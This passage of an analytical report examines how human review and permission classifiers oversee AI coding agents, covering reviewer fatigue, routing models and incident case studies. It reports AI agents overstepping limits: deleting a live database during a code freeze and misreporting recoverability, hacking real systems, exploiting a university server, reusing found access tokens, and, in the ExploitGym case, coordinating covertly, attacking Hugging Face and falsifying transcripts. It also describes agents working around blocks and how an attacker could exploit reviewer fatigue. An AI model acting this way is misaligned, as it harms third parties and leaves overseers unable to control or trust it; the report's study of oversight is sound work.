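The share of risky actions a checker misses will depend on how a team writes its requests. Suppose a checker misses 17% of risky actions when the request makes the limits clear and 81% when it doesn't. If a tenth of the risky actions follow unclear requests, the checker will miss about 23% overall. If half of them do, the same checker will miss 49%.

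## How much human review catches

Permission checkers miss some dangerous actions, so a cautious designer may want to send doubtful actions to a person. Review makes an action safer only if the person notices what is wrong with it. In the formula for when review is worthwhile, q is the share of errors a reviewer catches.

### A dangerous command among routine ones

Anthropic measured something close to q in a study it published in August 2026, when it made auto mode the default in Claude Code. A research vendor hired 1,053 testers to do coding work in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Anthropic compared the testers' decisions with those of auto mode's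 classifier on the same commands.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 (13.6%) |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 (86.4%) |
| Total | 937 (89%) | 116 (11%) | 1,053 |

If a person had also checked whatever the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands on these figures, just six more than the classifier alone. Testers refused 14.6% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5.2% of those it allowed, so the commands that got past the classifier were also harder for people to spot.

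Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue can explain only some of the misses, because testers let through about five in six dangerous commands even at the start. It may not explain all of the decline either. Anthropic does not report randomizing when the dangerous command appeared, and the testers who reached a fiftieth prompt may have been the ones who clicked fastest.

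Anthropic was testing its own product and had a commercial interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose by approving a destructive command, though knowing that someone was evaluating them may have made them more careful. The main comparison didn't need random assignment, since the testers and the classifier judged the same commands. But those commands were clearly dangerous, which is the kind the classifier is best at blocking, and Willison points out that it still let through 11% of them. Checkers did much worse on the deliberately ambiguous requests in AmPermBench, and nobody has published a comparable human result.

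### What users approve and reject

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. This rate alone reveals little about how well users review, because a perfect reviewer would also approve 97% of prompts if 97% of the commands were harmless. Anthropic suspects that many users approve by reflex. Part of its evidence is that users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work. The comparison gives this suspicion some support, but users may reject a plan simply because they want a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how often they catch problems.

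By June 2026, 62% of users had switched off permission checks at some point or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. Almost half of active command-line users had written a rule that allowed some shell commands automatically, and most of those rules let an interpreter such as Python run anything. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*. They warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a stable preference, because the approvals may reflect fatigue. A router that learns from a user's past approvals could learn to let through the kinds of requests the user had stopped reading.

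Anthropic's third piece of evidence comes from real sessions in May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged. All came from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. A model graded the severity of any harm in each session from 0 to 10, where a 7 was harm such as deleting rows from a live database. It separately graded how explicitly the user had asked for the action. Harm of at least 7 that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of the auto mode sessions.

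This is weaker evidence than the tester study. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The preselection could also produce such a gap by itself. Suppose each mode has ten seriously harmful sessions and the pipeline flags all of them, along with 150 harmless manual sessions and 390 harmless auto mode sessions. The harmful share of flagged sessions would then be 6.3% for manual approval and 2.5% for auto mode. Comparing the risk of the two modes would require the rate of harmful sessions among all sessions.

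### Evidence from outside the vendor

People did better in an independent experiment with plainer prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of email, travel and purchases. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who judged every action blocked 59.6% of those seven.

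Several differences could explain why this is much higher than 13.6%. Yan's prompts described each action in ordinary words, including the data, recipient or amount involved, whereas a shell command can be hard to read. The session was also short, and more than a third of the actions were overreach. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. In one experiment in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), people labelling images missed more than half of the targets when only 10% of the images contained one. Pooling several people's labels made this worse, because most of them had missed the same targets. If permission prompts work the same way, adding a second and third reviewer may not help much when dangerous commands are rare.

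Some approvals in Yan's study may not have been mistakes. Many travellers would welcome an unrequested call to the airport to confirm their flight, and participants who judged every action approved one 88% of the time. They approved an unrequested public post about the trip 21% of the time.

Another group in the study wrote standing rules in advance for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" over "allow" or "never" for 114 of 140 rules. When those rules sent them an overreaching action, they approved it 67% of the time, compared with 40% for people who judged every action. The rules determined which actions each person saw, so this isn't a clean comparison. Still, an "ask" rule depends on the reviewer's decision, and people explicitly approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead in this group.

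Developers who carefully review an agent's code may still approve its actions without close review. In *From Delegation to Action Approval*, Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Knowing about the risks didn't seem to help either. Of the developers who knew of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice involving agents, 70% often approved some actions without close review, compared with 43% of those who knew of none. The developers reported their own habits, and the sample was not representative.

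Some approval prompts don't contain enough information for even an attentive user to judge the request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of trouble with agents and files and counts user review as a contributing factor in 105. In 80 of these the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative; some reports involved both. A request to run "python3 setup.py", for example, looks routine, but approving it permits whatever the script contains.

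Reviewers may also not realise they have missed something. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people oversaw agents whose work sometimes contained a defect that caused no visible failure. The participants ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although their success at finding defects varied a lot. A router therefore can't rely on reviewers to report which of their approvals need a second look.

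*Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025) tested people on web pages designed to manipulate them. In 14 of 16 tasks, participants were less likely to fall for the manipulation when supervising an agent. They often avoided it by stopping the task as soon as the agent did something unexpected, and they noticed less of the rest of the page. Stopping at the first surprise is a reasonable way to supervise a purchase, but a developer who did the same with a coding agent would stop a lot of harmless work.

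### What a needless referral costs

The earlier example assumed that the AI errs on 2% of tasks and that a review costs $5. The lower q is, the more an error must cost before review is worthwhile:

| Share of errors caught (q) | Break-even cost of an error |
|---|---|
| 50%, as assumed earlier | $500 |
| 17%, as early in the testers' sessions | $1,470 |
| 13.6%, the testers' average | $1,840 |
| 5%, as after 50 prompts | $5,000 |

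These figures are illustrative. The testers' rates are for planted dangerous commands, and a firm's reviewers may catch a different share of ordinary errors. An approval that takes a few seconds also costs much less than $5. If each approval costs ten cents, the break-even point at 13.6% falls to about $37, and asking a person seems worthwhile for almost anything.

The formula omits the effect of one prompt on the next. Suppose that the prompts caused the decline in the testers' catch rate from 17% to 5%, and that the decline was steady over 50 prompts. Each prompt then lowered the chance of catching a later dangerous command by about 0.24 percentage points. If one session in 100 contains a later command that would cost $50,000, each needless prompt before it adds 0.0024 × $50,000 ÷ 100 = $1.20 to the expected loss, which is 12 times the cost of the click. A router that counts only the reviewer's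 time will therefore refer too many tasks, and the extra referrals will make reviewers less likely to catch dangerous commands.

### Reviewers who get tired

Turan (2026) simulated this effect in *Oversight Has a Capacity* with 125 coding-agent actions. A guard gives each action a risk score and sends those above a threshold to a simulated reviewer. The reviewer catches every dangerous action until fatigue starts after a set number of reviews. The chance of catching one then falls by two percentage points per review until it reaches 20%. If fatigue starts after 25 reviews, the chance is 70% at the fortieth review and 20% from the sixty-fifth onward.

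| Reviews before fatigue starts | Safest share to refer | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard refers everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Referring every action to a human is never the safest policy here, but that result follows from the fatigue curve, which Turan assumed and did not measure on people. The percentages in the table are also a poor guide to practice, because Turan chose mostly difficult actions and labelled two-thirds of them dangerous. Nearly all actions in ordinary work are safe, so the best share to refer is probably far lower.

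An attacker could exploit reviewer fatigue by submitting many harmless actions before a malicious one. In Turan's simulation, when the guard referred 88% of routine actions to the reviewer, the attack succeeded 40% of the time after 50 harmless actions. When the guard referred 26%, the attack always failed until the attacker had added about 100.

*Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) accounts for fatigue when deciding which cases to send to a human expert. Its simulated experts improve during a short warm-up, then get worse with every case they receive, and recover only between sessions. The router counts those cases and learns to save the expert for when it matters most. In a test on photographs from 100 categories, its accuracy averaged over all levels of coverage was 74.0%, compared with 71.0% for the best router that ignored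 fatigue. The advantage was five percentage points when experts tired rapidly and less than one when they hardly tired.

### Reviewers whose accuracy drifts

People don't all tire in the same way, and some get better with practice. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists whose specificity, the share of healthy cases they correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. The paper's router learns from training data how an expert's performance changes, rather than assuming a particular pattern, and also tracks whether the expert's latest answers were right.

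In a test on chest X-rays with a simulated radiologist who tired over each working day, this raised the system's AUROC, which measures how well it ranks sick patients above healthy ones, from 0.792 to 0.836. The researchers had exaggerated the effect of fatigue to make the methods easier to tell apart. When they replayed the recorded answers of three people who had labelled photographs, accuracy rose by 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 percentage points, although the smallest gain could be due to chance.

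The router learns how an expert is doing only from the cases it defers to them. If it stops sending work to a tired expert, it can't detect when that expert has recovered, so the researchers suggest deferring a case occasionally to find out. For the router to learn from a deferred case, someone must also establish the right answer soon afterwards, which is seldom possible when the reviewer's job is to approve an agent's commands.

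### Reviewers with a queue

*To Defer or Not to Defer?* models experts who are always right but can't keep up. In its main experiments, the penalty is 1 for a wrong answer, 0.25 for asking an expert, and 0.03 per round for each question in the queue. If experts answered at once, it would be best to send them any question that the AI has less than a 75% chance of getting right. When they can take a question from the queue in only 35% of rounds, the cutoff is never above about 69%, and it falls further as the queue grows. When experts couldn't answer everything at once, this queue-based cutoff generally led to much lower penalties than rules that ignored the queue.

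Fatigue and queues probably make each other worse, since people with a long queue tend to hurry, but none of these models includes both. All three also treat every error as equally serious. A router that lowers its cutoff at busy times will let the AI handle more tasks alone, including some where a mistake would be very harmful. Making the agent wait for review would be safer for those tasks.

### Fewer and larger reviews

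If attention is scarce, a firm can ask people fewer questions and make each one more informative. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) surveys existing designs and finds that most approval prompts show only a raw command, the least informative format. It cites Anthropic's figure that running commands inside a sandbox cut approval prompts in Claude Code by 84%. In another design, the user approves a plan instead of each step.

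The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar and Passi, 2026) set limits in advance, planned with the agent, watched it work and reviewed the result. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) proposes placing a few checkpoints inside a task, instead of having users approve every step or check only at the end. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 people in its user study preferred this to a single confirmation at the end.

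The evidence is mixed on whether people catch more errors with the designs they prefer. In one version of Yan's experiment, a model automatically approved eight harmless actions, which cut the prompts from 18 to ten. Participants spent about 12 seconds on each remaining prompt instead of eight seconds, yet they blocked 53.9% of the overreaching actions, no more than the people who saw all 18 prompts. A session of about two minutes may be too short for fatigue to matter, but the result suggests that fewer prompts do not always lead to better decisions.

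Larger reviews can also be harder. More than half of the developers surveyed by Wu and colleagues had difficulty reviewing large changes or changes to several files. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), people who read long records of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. Simply bundling 50 commands into one approval would probably make review less effective. Showing people the effect of an action may help more. In Wu and colleagues' survey, developers who inspected diffs, which show exactly what changed in a file, were less likely to approve destructive commands or access to secrets.

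Who does the reviewing also matters. A developer who wants to finish a job has a reason to approve whatever the agent needs for it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends choosing reviewers who don't benefit from the approval. It also recommends rotating people between tasks and having them regularly do the work without AI, so they keep the skills to judge that work.

The most promising use of a larger review is to settle questions that only the user can answer. A person reading a plan can say whose files the agent may delete and which servers it may access. Permission checkers made far fewer mistakes once they had limits like these. The checker could compare each command with the limits and alert the user only when the agent needed to go beyond them.

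## Tasks that looked harmless and were not

Better reviewers can't help if a task is never sent for review. In most of the cases below, people or software treated a task as safe enough to run without review, and it then did damage or came close. The usual mistake was to underestimate the stakes, more than the AI's chance of error, because nobody had considered everything the task could affect.

### False beliefs about the environment

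In July 2026 Anthropic was running an automated test that seemed low-risk. Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, made up example tasks for randomly selected web pages and carried them out. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), the model was told never to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but its instructions didn't rule out filling in forms.

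On July 18 Claude reached a page about an unsolved homicide that had a Philadelphia police tip form. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) quotes the opening of its message: "I may have information regarding this case." The message also mentioned someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. Claude left the name and contact fields empty and submitted the form.

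The tip did little harm. Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police found it in the site's records, marked as spam and never forwarded. They looked only because Anthropic told them about it in October. Anthropic had taken 72 days, until September 28, to find it.

Anyone reading the page could have learned that the form went to people investigating a murder, which would have changed the estimate. Nobody rating the whole test in advance could have known this, because the test picked its pages at random. A check just before submission could have revealed it, and also that the sender of an anonymous tip can't easily withdraw it. Anthropic says Claude was probably only producing example content and not trying to mislead anyone, which would mean it was treating a live police form as an exercise.

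Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. The tests looked harmless because the targets were supposed to be simulated and Claude's instructions stated that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected it to the open internet. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) traces the misconfiguration to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the partner that built the tests.

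The models ran without the safeguards against hacking that Anthropic puts in its released products, which is normal for such tests, so isolation was the main protection for outsiders. Someone could have tested the isolation before the first run by trying to reach an outside address from inside the environment.

The third case is disputed. In mid-December 2025, some customers of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, lost access to a cost-tracking tool for 13 hours. The outage affected only one of AWS's two regions in mainland China. *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* repeats the Financial Times's account, in which engineers let Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, make certain changes and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment". That is an ordinary way to fix a test environment, but here a live service depended on the environment.

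Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically misconfigured access controls, which can cause trouble with any developer tool. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company calls AI's involvement a coincidence and says Kiro requests authorization before acting. The Decoder reports that the engineers didn't need a second person's approval, which Amazon normally requires.

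The two accounts are compatible. Amazon is right that permissions determine how much damage an error can do, whoever is using the tool. But that doesn't settle whether an engineer working by hand would also have chosen to delete a live environment. In either account, the useful fact was that the change could reach a live service, and the access settings would have shown this beforehand.

Amazon has since required peer review for access to production, the systems that customers use. Amazon describes the rule as depending on which systems a change can reach, not on whether an AI made it. The Decoder remarks that adding such safeguards only afterwards fits poorly with the claim that the incident was simply user error.

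### Shared resources

An agent can understand its task and still damage something it shares with others. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software businesses, was building an application with an agent from Replit, a company that lets people create software by describing it. By Lemkin's public account, the agent erased the application's live database while it was under instructions to change nothing. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

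Changing a database is routine while an application is being built. This change went ahead because the agent could write to the database directly and no software enforced the freeze, which existed only as text in the conversation. Most importantly, development work and real records shared one database. In response, Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, announced that the company would separate the two automatically.

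The agent also told Lemkin that it couldn't restore the data, but Lemkin then restored it. That error made the damage look worse than it was. The opposite error, calling an irreversible action reversible, would be more dangerous in a router, which is a reason not to rely on an agent's assessment of whether its own action is reversible.

On July 8, 2026, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of whether agents can exploit known weaknesses in software. Each agent was meant to work in isolation from the others, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The separation turned out to be incomplete, but under the plan an attack should have affected only a practice target, so there was little reason for anyone to approve individual steps.

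The agents all installed software from the same internal store, which wasn't designed to keep them apart. Some noticed traces of one another there and began using the store to communicate. Over the next five days, about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through it. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a real company whose platform people use to share AI models.

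Anyone checking before the test began could have learned that the store did not separate users and that some tasks might be impossible, though METR notes that it can be hard to tell which ones. Most of the agents that started looking for ways to cheat had impossible tasks.

The attack also rested on a false belief. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to generate the codes that served as proof of success, but they didn't submit them, because they thought the scoring system would check their records and disqualify them. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scoring worked. As METR understands it, OpenAI had never implemented that check, so submitting the codes would have been enough.

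Giving each agent a separate store would have closed the most important route, but METR found that the agents also communicated in other ways. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable.

### Harmless steps that combine

Most of what the OpenAI agents did on the message board would have looked minor to a router that saw one agent at a time. They asked questions, passed on findings and ran small experiments for others. One agent became a coordinator and, while it was active, sent about a tenth of the assignments on the board. Other agents divided up the work it gave them and passed parts on. Of 30 agents that METR picked at random, nine had received an assignment that traced back to the coordinator.

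Some agents took on experiments that were likely to make them fail their own tasks, because the results would help the group. A router designed on the assumption that each agent is working on its own assignment would misclassify such a step. The earlier formula, which adds up small independent risks, wouldn't capture it either, since the steps were useful only because other agents built on them.

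METR quotes agents that joined the attack on Hugging Face even though they recognised that it was outside their assigned task, so a monitor reading their reasoning would have had a clear signal. There was also time to act on it, since the first message went up on the evening of July 8 and the attack began on July 11.

A single agent can also build up a harmful sequence of steps. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) lists four types of unintended action, one of which is using a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. In the example that Bot Mutiny retells, Claude Mythos Preview needed a university's online tool for a scientific analysis and couldn't reach it. It retrieved a file from the university's server, studied it, found a flaw and used that to run commands there. Because the earlier steps only involved reading, a router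 that exempts reading from review could not have intervened until Claude was running commands on the university's server.

### Hidden links

Sometimes a harmless thing is already linked to a harmful one before the task starts, and nobody has recorded the link. Claude Mythos 5, another Anthropic model, read the settings file of a local government's property map, which contained working access tokens (strings of characters that a server accepts as proof of permission). It used them to send requests directly to the server behind the map. In a separate case, it took a token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the fee.

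The settings file looked like public information because anyone could open it. That was a reasonable basis for letting Claude read the file, but not for letting it use the tokens inside. It was still unclear who had issued the tokens and for what purpose, and a router could have requested that information when Claude first tried to use one.

The most damaging case in this group did not involve AI agents. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike had two ways of updating its program that watches Windows computers for signs of an attack. It tested new code extensively and released it gradually, and customers could choose to stay a version behind. New detection data, which told the existing code what to look for, went to all customers at once after passing an automated check. The lighter process seemed reasonable because the data didn't change any code.

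CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis*, published that August, traces the failure to a type of detection data that had 21 fields, when the program on customers' computers supplied only 20 values to compare with them. The validator checked the data as if there would be 21 values. Earlier updates of this type had all contained a wildcard, which matches any value, in the last field, so the program had never tried to read the missing value.

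On July 19 a CrowdStrike update put a specific condition in the twenty-first field, and the validator passed it. The program tried to read a value that didn't exist, and Windows crashed. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but by then it had disabled about 8.5 million computers, by Microsoft's estimate, and many had to be repaired by hand.

CrowdStrike could have found the mismatch at any time since February, when it released the code that supplied only 20 values. Loading the update on a single test computer would also have revealed it. Instead, the company relied partly on the success of earlier updates. None of them had tested the twenty-first field, so their success was no evidence that an update using it would work. A confidence threshold has the same weakness when new tasks differ from those used to calibrate it.

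Anthropic also credits its permission checker with stopping an action whose danger was easy to overlook. A user had asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing information, and Claude chose a role that included full administrative control of the company's cloud account. Granting a role is a routine administrative step, and the danger lay in the permissions attached to this one. The checker detected that the role went far beyond the request. The user had stated the limit in the request, which gave the checker an advantage that the CrowdStrike validator lacked.

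### Scale

CrowdStrike's faulty update would have been a small problem on one computer, but the company sent it to all its customers at once, before the first crash occurred. If the company had first sent it to 1% of the computers that eventually crashed and stopped there, about 85,000 would have failed instead of 8.5 million. CrowdStrike has since introduced gradual releases for detection data as well.

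Inside Anthropic, Claude once tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 pods, the units in which a computing cluster runs software. It had also prepared deletions that would have taken hundreds of specialised chips away from running training jobs. Developers stop processes all the time, but this command was different because it targeted so many pods and work was in progress on them. The checker flagged the commands before they ran.

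Counting the things a command would affect is one of the easier ways to estimate the stakes, since a program can often list them before running the command. Counting would not have helped in Philadelphia, where the harm came from a single form.

### Failures that come first

In many of these cases, the agent had just failed at something. The university's tool was out of reach, and many of the ExploitGym tasks were impossible. When Claude failed to upload a report to an internal drive, it tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site, and Anthropic's checker stopped that too. Anthropic gives further examples based on its internal incident log. After a login error, an agent began searching through settings for other credentials. After a deployment failed a preliminary check, another agent retried with an option that skipped verification.

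Anthropic uses the term "persistence" for cases where Claude cannot complete a task as given and works around a restriction instead of stopping. The company applies the term to most of the actions in its October report, including a group in which Claude used link-shortening services to get past limits on its tool for fetching web pages.

A router can therefore use a failure as evidence about the risk of the next action. The user approved uploading the report to an internal drive, and a router that rated the task then would have been right to call it low-risk. That rating went out of date when the upload failed. A router could apply stricter checks to the next few actions after each failure, including actions it would normally exempt. But this might cause many false alarms, because coding agents run into errors constantly and usually respond harmlessly, for example by correcting a typo. An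 agent may also respond to a block by the router as it would to any other failure.

Anthropic has turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This limits what an agent can reach after a failure, whatever it tries.

### Why a list of incidents gives no miss rate

It is tempting to count cases like these and conclude that routers fail often, or rarely. The count can't support either conclusion. A list of incidents contains only some of the risky tasks that a router let through, and it leaves out the miss rate's denominator, all the risky tasks the router received. In symbols,

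known incidents = risky tasks × miss rate × share of misses that do harm × share of those that someone discovers

Suppose that two firms use different routers. In both firms, a tenth of misses do harm and someone discovers half of the harm.

| | Firm A | Firm B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky tasks in a year | 1,000 | 100 |
| Miss rate | 10% | 60% |
| Risky tasks let through | 100 | 60 |
| Known incidents | 5 | 3 |

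Firm B has the shorter list, although its router misses risky tasks six times as often. It simply receives fewer of them.

People may also discover only a small share of such incidents. Anthropic found its first three break-ins by having an AI agent search about 141,000 records of its hacking tests. That search left out a set of tests that also had internet access. Anthropic came across those tests in August, while collecting records to give to METR, and found a fourth break-in, from January. It then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan selected. It found the same four cases and no others as serious.

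The wider search makes it less likely that a fifth case of that kind remains hidden, but it still doesn't give a miss rate. Three incidents in 141,000 records is one in 47,000, while four in 481 million is one in 120 million. The difference comes almost entirely from which records Anthropic counted, and most of those records never involved a risky action.

Records may also be inaccurate. METR estimates that about 7% of the OpenAI agents' transcripts it evaluated were falsified in places, because the agents had found a way to make one command appear as another. All the falsification it saw was small in scale, but a search that relied on those transcripts could still have missed an action that an agent had concealed this way.

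The number of actions a router has stopped does not show what share of harmful actions it lets through. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll company, auto mode's classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, and takes this as evidence that the classifier is useful. It may be, but false alarms alone could produce that figure. At the 0.4% false-alarm rate Anthropic measured in March, a session with 26 checked actions, all of them safe, has a 9.9% chance of at least one block (1 − 0.996^26).

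The three actions stopped inside Anthropic are better evidence, because Anthropic describes what would have happened. They show that the classifier can recognise several kinds of danger. But Anthropic chose them for an announcement that made auto mode the default, and it didn't list comparable actions that got through. The company has also built tools that blocked every case in its October report when it tested them. But a router should pass a test made up of the failures that prompted it, and it could do much worse on new ones.

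Public lists are selective in another way, since they depend on what companies disclose and what journalists find interesting. Many less visible failures, such as a lost file that nobody reports, never appear in the press. The AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, includes several articles about the AWS interruption and Amazon's denial that AI caused it. Whether the interruption counts as a router's miss depends on whose account one accepts.

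Hindsight also makes the missing facts look easier to spot than they were. Before the Philadelphia test, who would receive a form was one of many things someone could have checked about thousands of possible web pages. A ban on submitting forms would have prevented the false tip, but it would also have blocked search boxes and other harmless forms. We can't tell from the incident how many, because a list of failures leaves out the safe tasks that a stricter rule would have stopped.

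## Who sets the rules for the router

A person deciding whether an agent may submit a particular web form considers a single action, but a rule on whether the agent may submit web forms at all settles thousands of actions that nobody has seen yet, probably including a few that whoever set the rule would have refused.

A single dialog box in Claude Code lets a developer decide one case or set how later ones are handled. Anthropic's documentation on permissions shows the prompt that appears when the agent wants to run a project's tests, which has four possible answers. A plain "yes" or "no" decides only that case. The developer can also say yes and choose "don't ask again" for this kind of command, which writes a rule that covers later sessions anywhere in that repository, or say yes and switch to auto mode, which hands most later decisions to the classifier. If the developer picks "don't ask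 again" for a line that chains several commands together, Claude Code may save up to five rules at once.

### Vendor, administrator, user

Anthropic writes the first version of the rules. It chooses the mode sessions start in, drafts the classifier's lists, and sets the number of blocks after which Claude Code turns back to the user. Nobody else can change that number.

When Anthropic launched auto mode as an optional preview in March 2026, Claude Code asked for approval by default before every file write and shell command. On August 14, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans. Enterprise customers kept the old default longer so their administrators could review the change. Anthropic says that in current versions, terminal sessions on every plan start in auto mode unless someone has chosen otherwise. The exception is organisations with the settings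 for HIPAA, the American health-privacy law, where sessions still start with manual approval.

People who had already chosen another mode kept it, though Claude Code may prompt them once about switching. For everyone else, the default changed from reviewing commands themselves to leaving them to the classifier.

An employer's administrator can override much of this through "managed settings". These can turn auto mode off, forbid the mode that bypasses permission checks, or make Claude Code ignore every permission rule users have written. Soldani (2026), in *Claude Code Complete User Handbook*, compares managed policy with written instructions, permission rules and sandboxes, and calls it "the only one of these a user cannot unset". Soldani's first question for any organisation is which mode each group of staff should start in and who may change it.

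Among ordinary permission rules, a ban overrides an approval, no matter who wrote them. A developer can therefore forbid something the employer permits, but can't lift the employer's bans.

In the classifier's own lists, a developer's exception can override an administrator's block. If an administrator blocks the deletion of cloud backups and a developer adds an exception for backups more than a month old, the exception applies even though the developer can't remove the administrator's entry. Anthropic warns in its configuration guide that the combined lists are "not a hard policy boundary". An administrator who wants no exceptions has to write the entry as a hard deny, which depends on the classifier recognising the action, or as a ban in the managed permission rules, which takes effect before the classifier runs.

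Even a hard deny, which no one can override by talking to the agent, can be removed by editing the settings. The built-in hard deny against leaking data disappears if someone customises the list of hard denies and leaves out "$defaults", the marker that keeps the standard entries. A developer could remove the rule this way by accident, unless managed settings also supply it.

Anthropic has also tried to stop the agent from setting its own rules. The classifier ignores rule lists stored in a project's folder, because a downloaded project could otherwise come with its own exceptions. By default, it also blocks Claude from approving its own pull requests or changing its permissions by typing into Claude Code's interface.

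After several blocks, Claude Code may offer to draft new rules that list trusted systems and sometimes exceptions, based partly on the commands Claude ran in recent sessions. The developer accepts or discards the whole draft and can edit single entries only afterwards. This is convenient and probably removes many false alarms, but it could also permit a habit that the developer never examined.

### Users who loosen and tighten

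By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt, and that share was growing by roughly one percentage point a week. These rules usually covered a whole interpreter, such as Python. About 5% of users allowed every shell command.

Anthropic uses these figures to argue for the new default, and they support part of its case. Officially, a person approved each command, but for many users this was no longer true. A vendor can't claim much credit for a strict default that half of its users have weakened.

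But the figures don't show that those users wanted less protection. A developer who allows all Python scripts may only have wanted to stop approving the same three scripts again and again. Auto mode suspends such broad rules, but they apply again when the user leaves it. If a developer goes back to manual approval for a delicate job, Python scripts may therefore run with no check.

Some users tighten the rules. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026) describes three companies that Anthropic chose as success stories, so they aren't typical. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers ban the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. A manager at Garner Health stopped auto mode from approving emails and chat messages to other people. An engineer at Gusto leaves auto mode when working on production infrastructure and checks each action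 by hand. Each rule reflects something these users knew about their work that Anthropic couldn't have written into a default for everyone.

### Meta's product reviews

A company can also change who reviews its own products. In May 2025, NPR reported on internal documents about how Meta checks new features for privacy and other risks before launch. According to Fortune's (2025) summary of the report, Meta planned to automate up to 90% of the assessments that people had done. TipRanks adds that a product team would fill in a questionnaire and receive an "instant decision" listing the risks AI had identified and the requirements to meet before launch. The plan included sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

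Meta replied that it was automating only "low-risk decisions" and still used human expertise for "novel and complex issues". That is compatible with the 90% figure if nine in ten product changes really are low-risk, which is plausible for a company that constantly makes small changes. But the dispute is then about who decides what counts as low-risk, and on what information. The team that answers the questionnaire also wants to launch, and even an honest team can answer incorrectly if, for example, it hasn't noticed that its feature reveals where teenagers are.

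TechRepublic's *Meta’s Automating 90% of Risk Assessments, ‘Creating Higher Risks’ Says Former Exec* quotes an NPR interviewee who defended using more AI because people "can only do so much in a period of time", but insisted on human checks. EPIC, an American privacy group, objects that these assessments need expertise from several disciplines and that AI can't make them accurately. Data on how often the questionnaire misses risks would do more to settle the question than either argument.

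Since 2012, an agreement with the US Federal Trade Commission has required Meta to review product updates for privacy, so the dispute is about whether people or AI should do the reviewing.

### Canada's questionnaire

Canada's federal government uses a questionnaire too, but the department that answers it doesn't decide what follows from the answers. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* covers systems that make, or help officials make, decisions affecting people's legal rights, privileges or interests, such as whether someone gets a benefit. The answers place each system at one of four impact levels. In the 2023 text, the levels work as follows:

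| Level | Typical effects | Who makes the final decision | Who approves the system |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | Reversible and brief | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| II | Likely reversible and short-term | The system may decide alone | No special approval |
| III | Hard to reverse and ongoing | A person | The department's deputy head |
| IV | Irreversible and perpetual | A person | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

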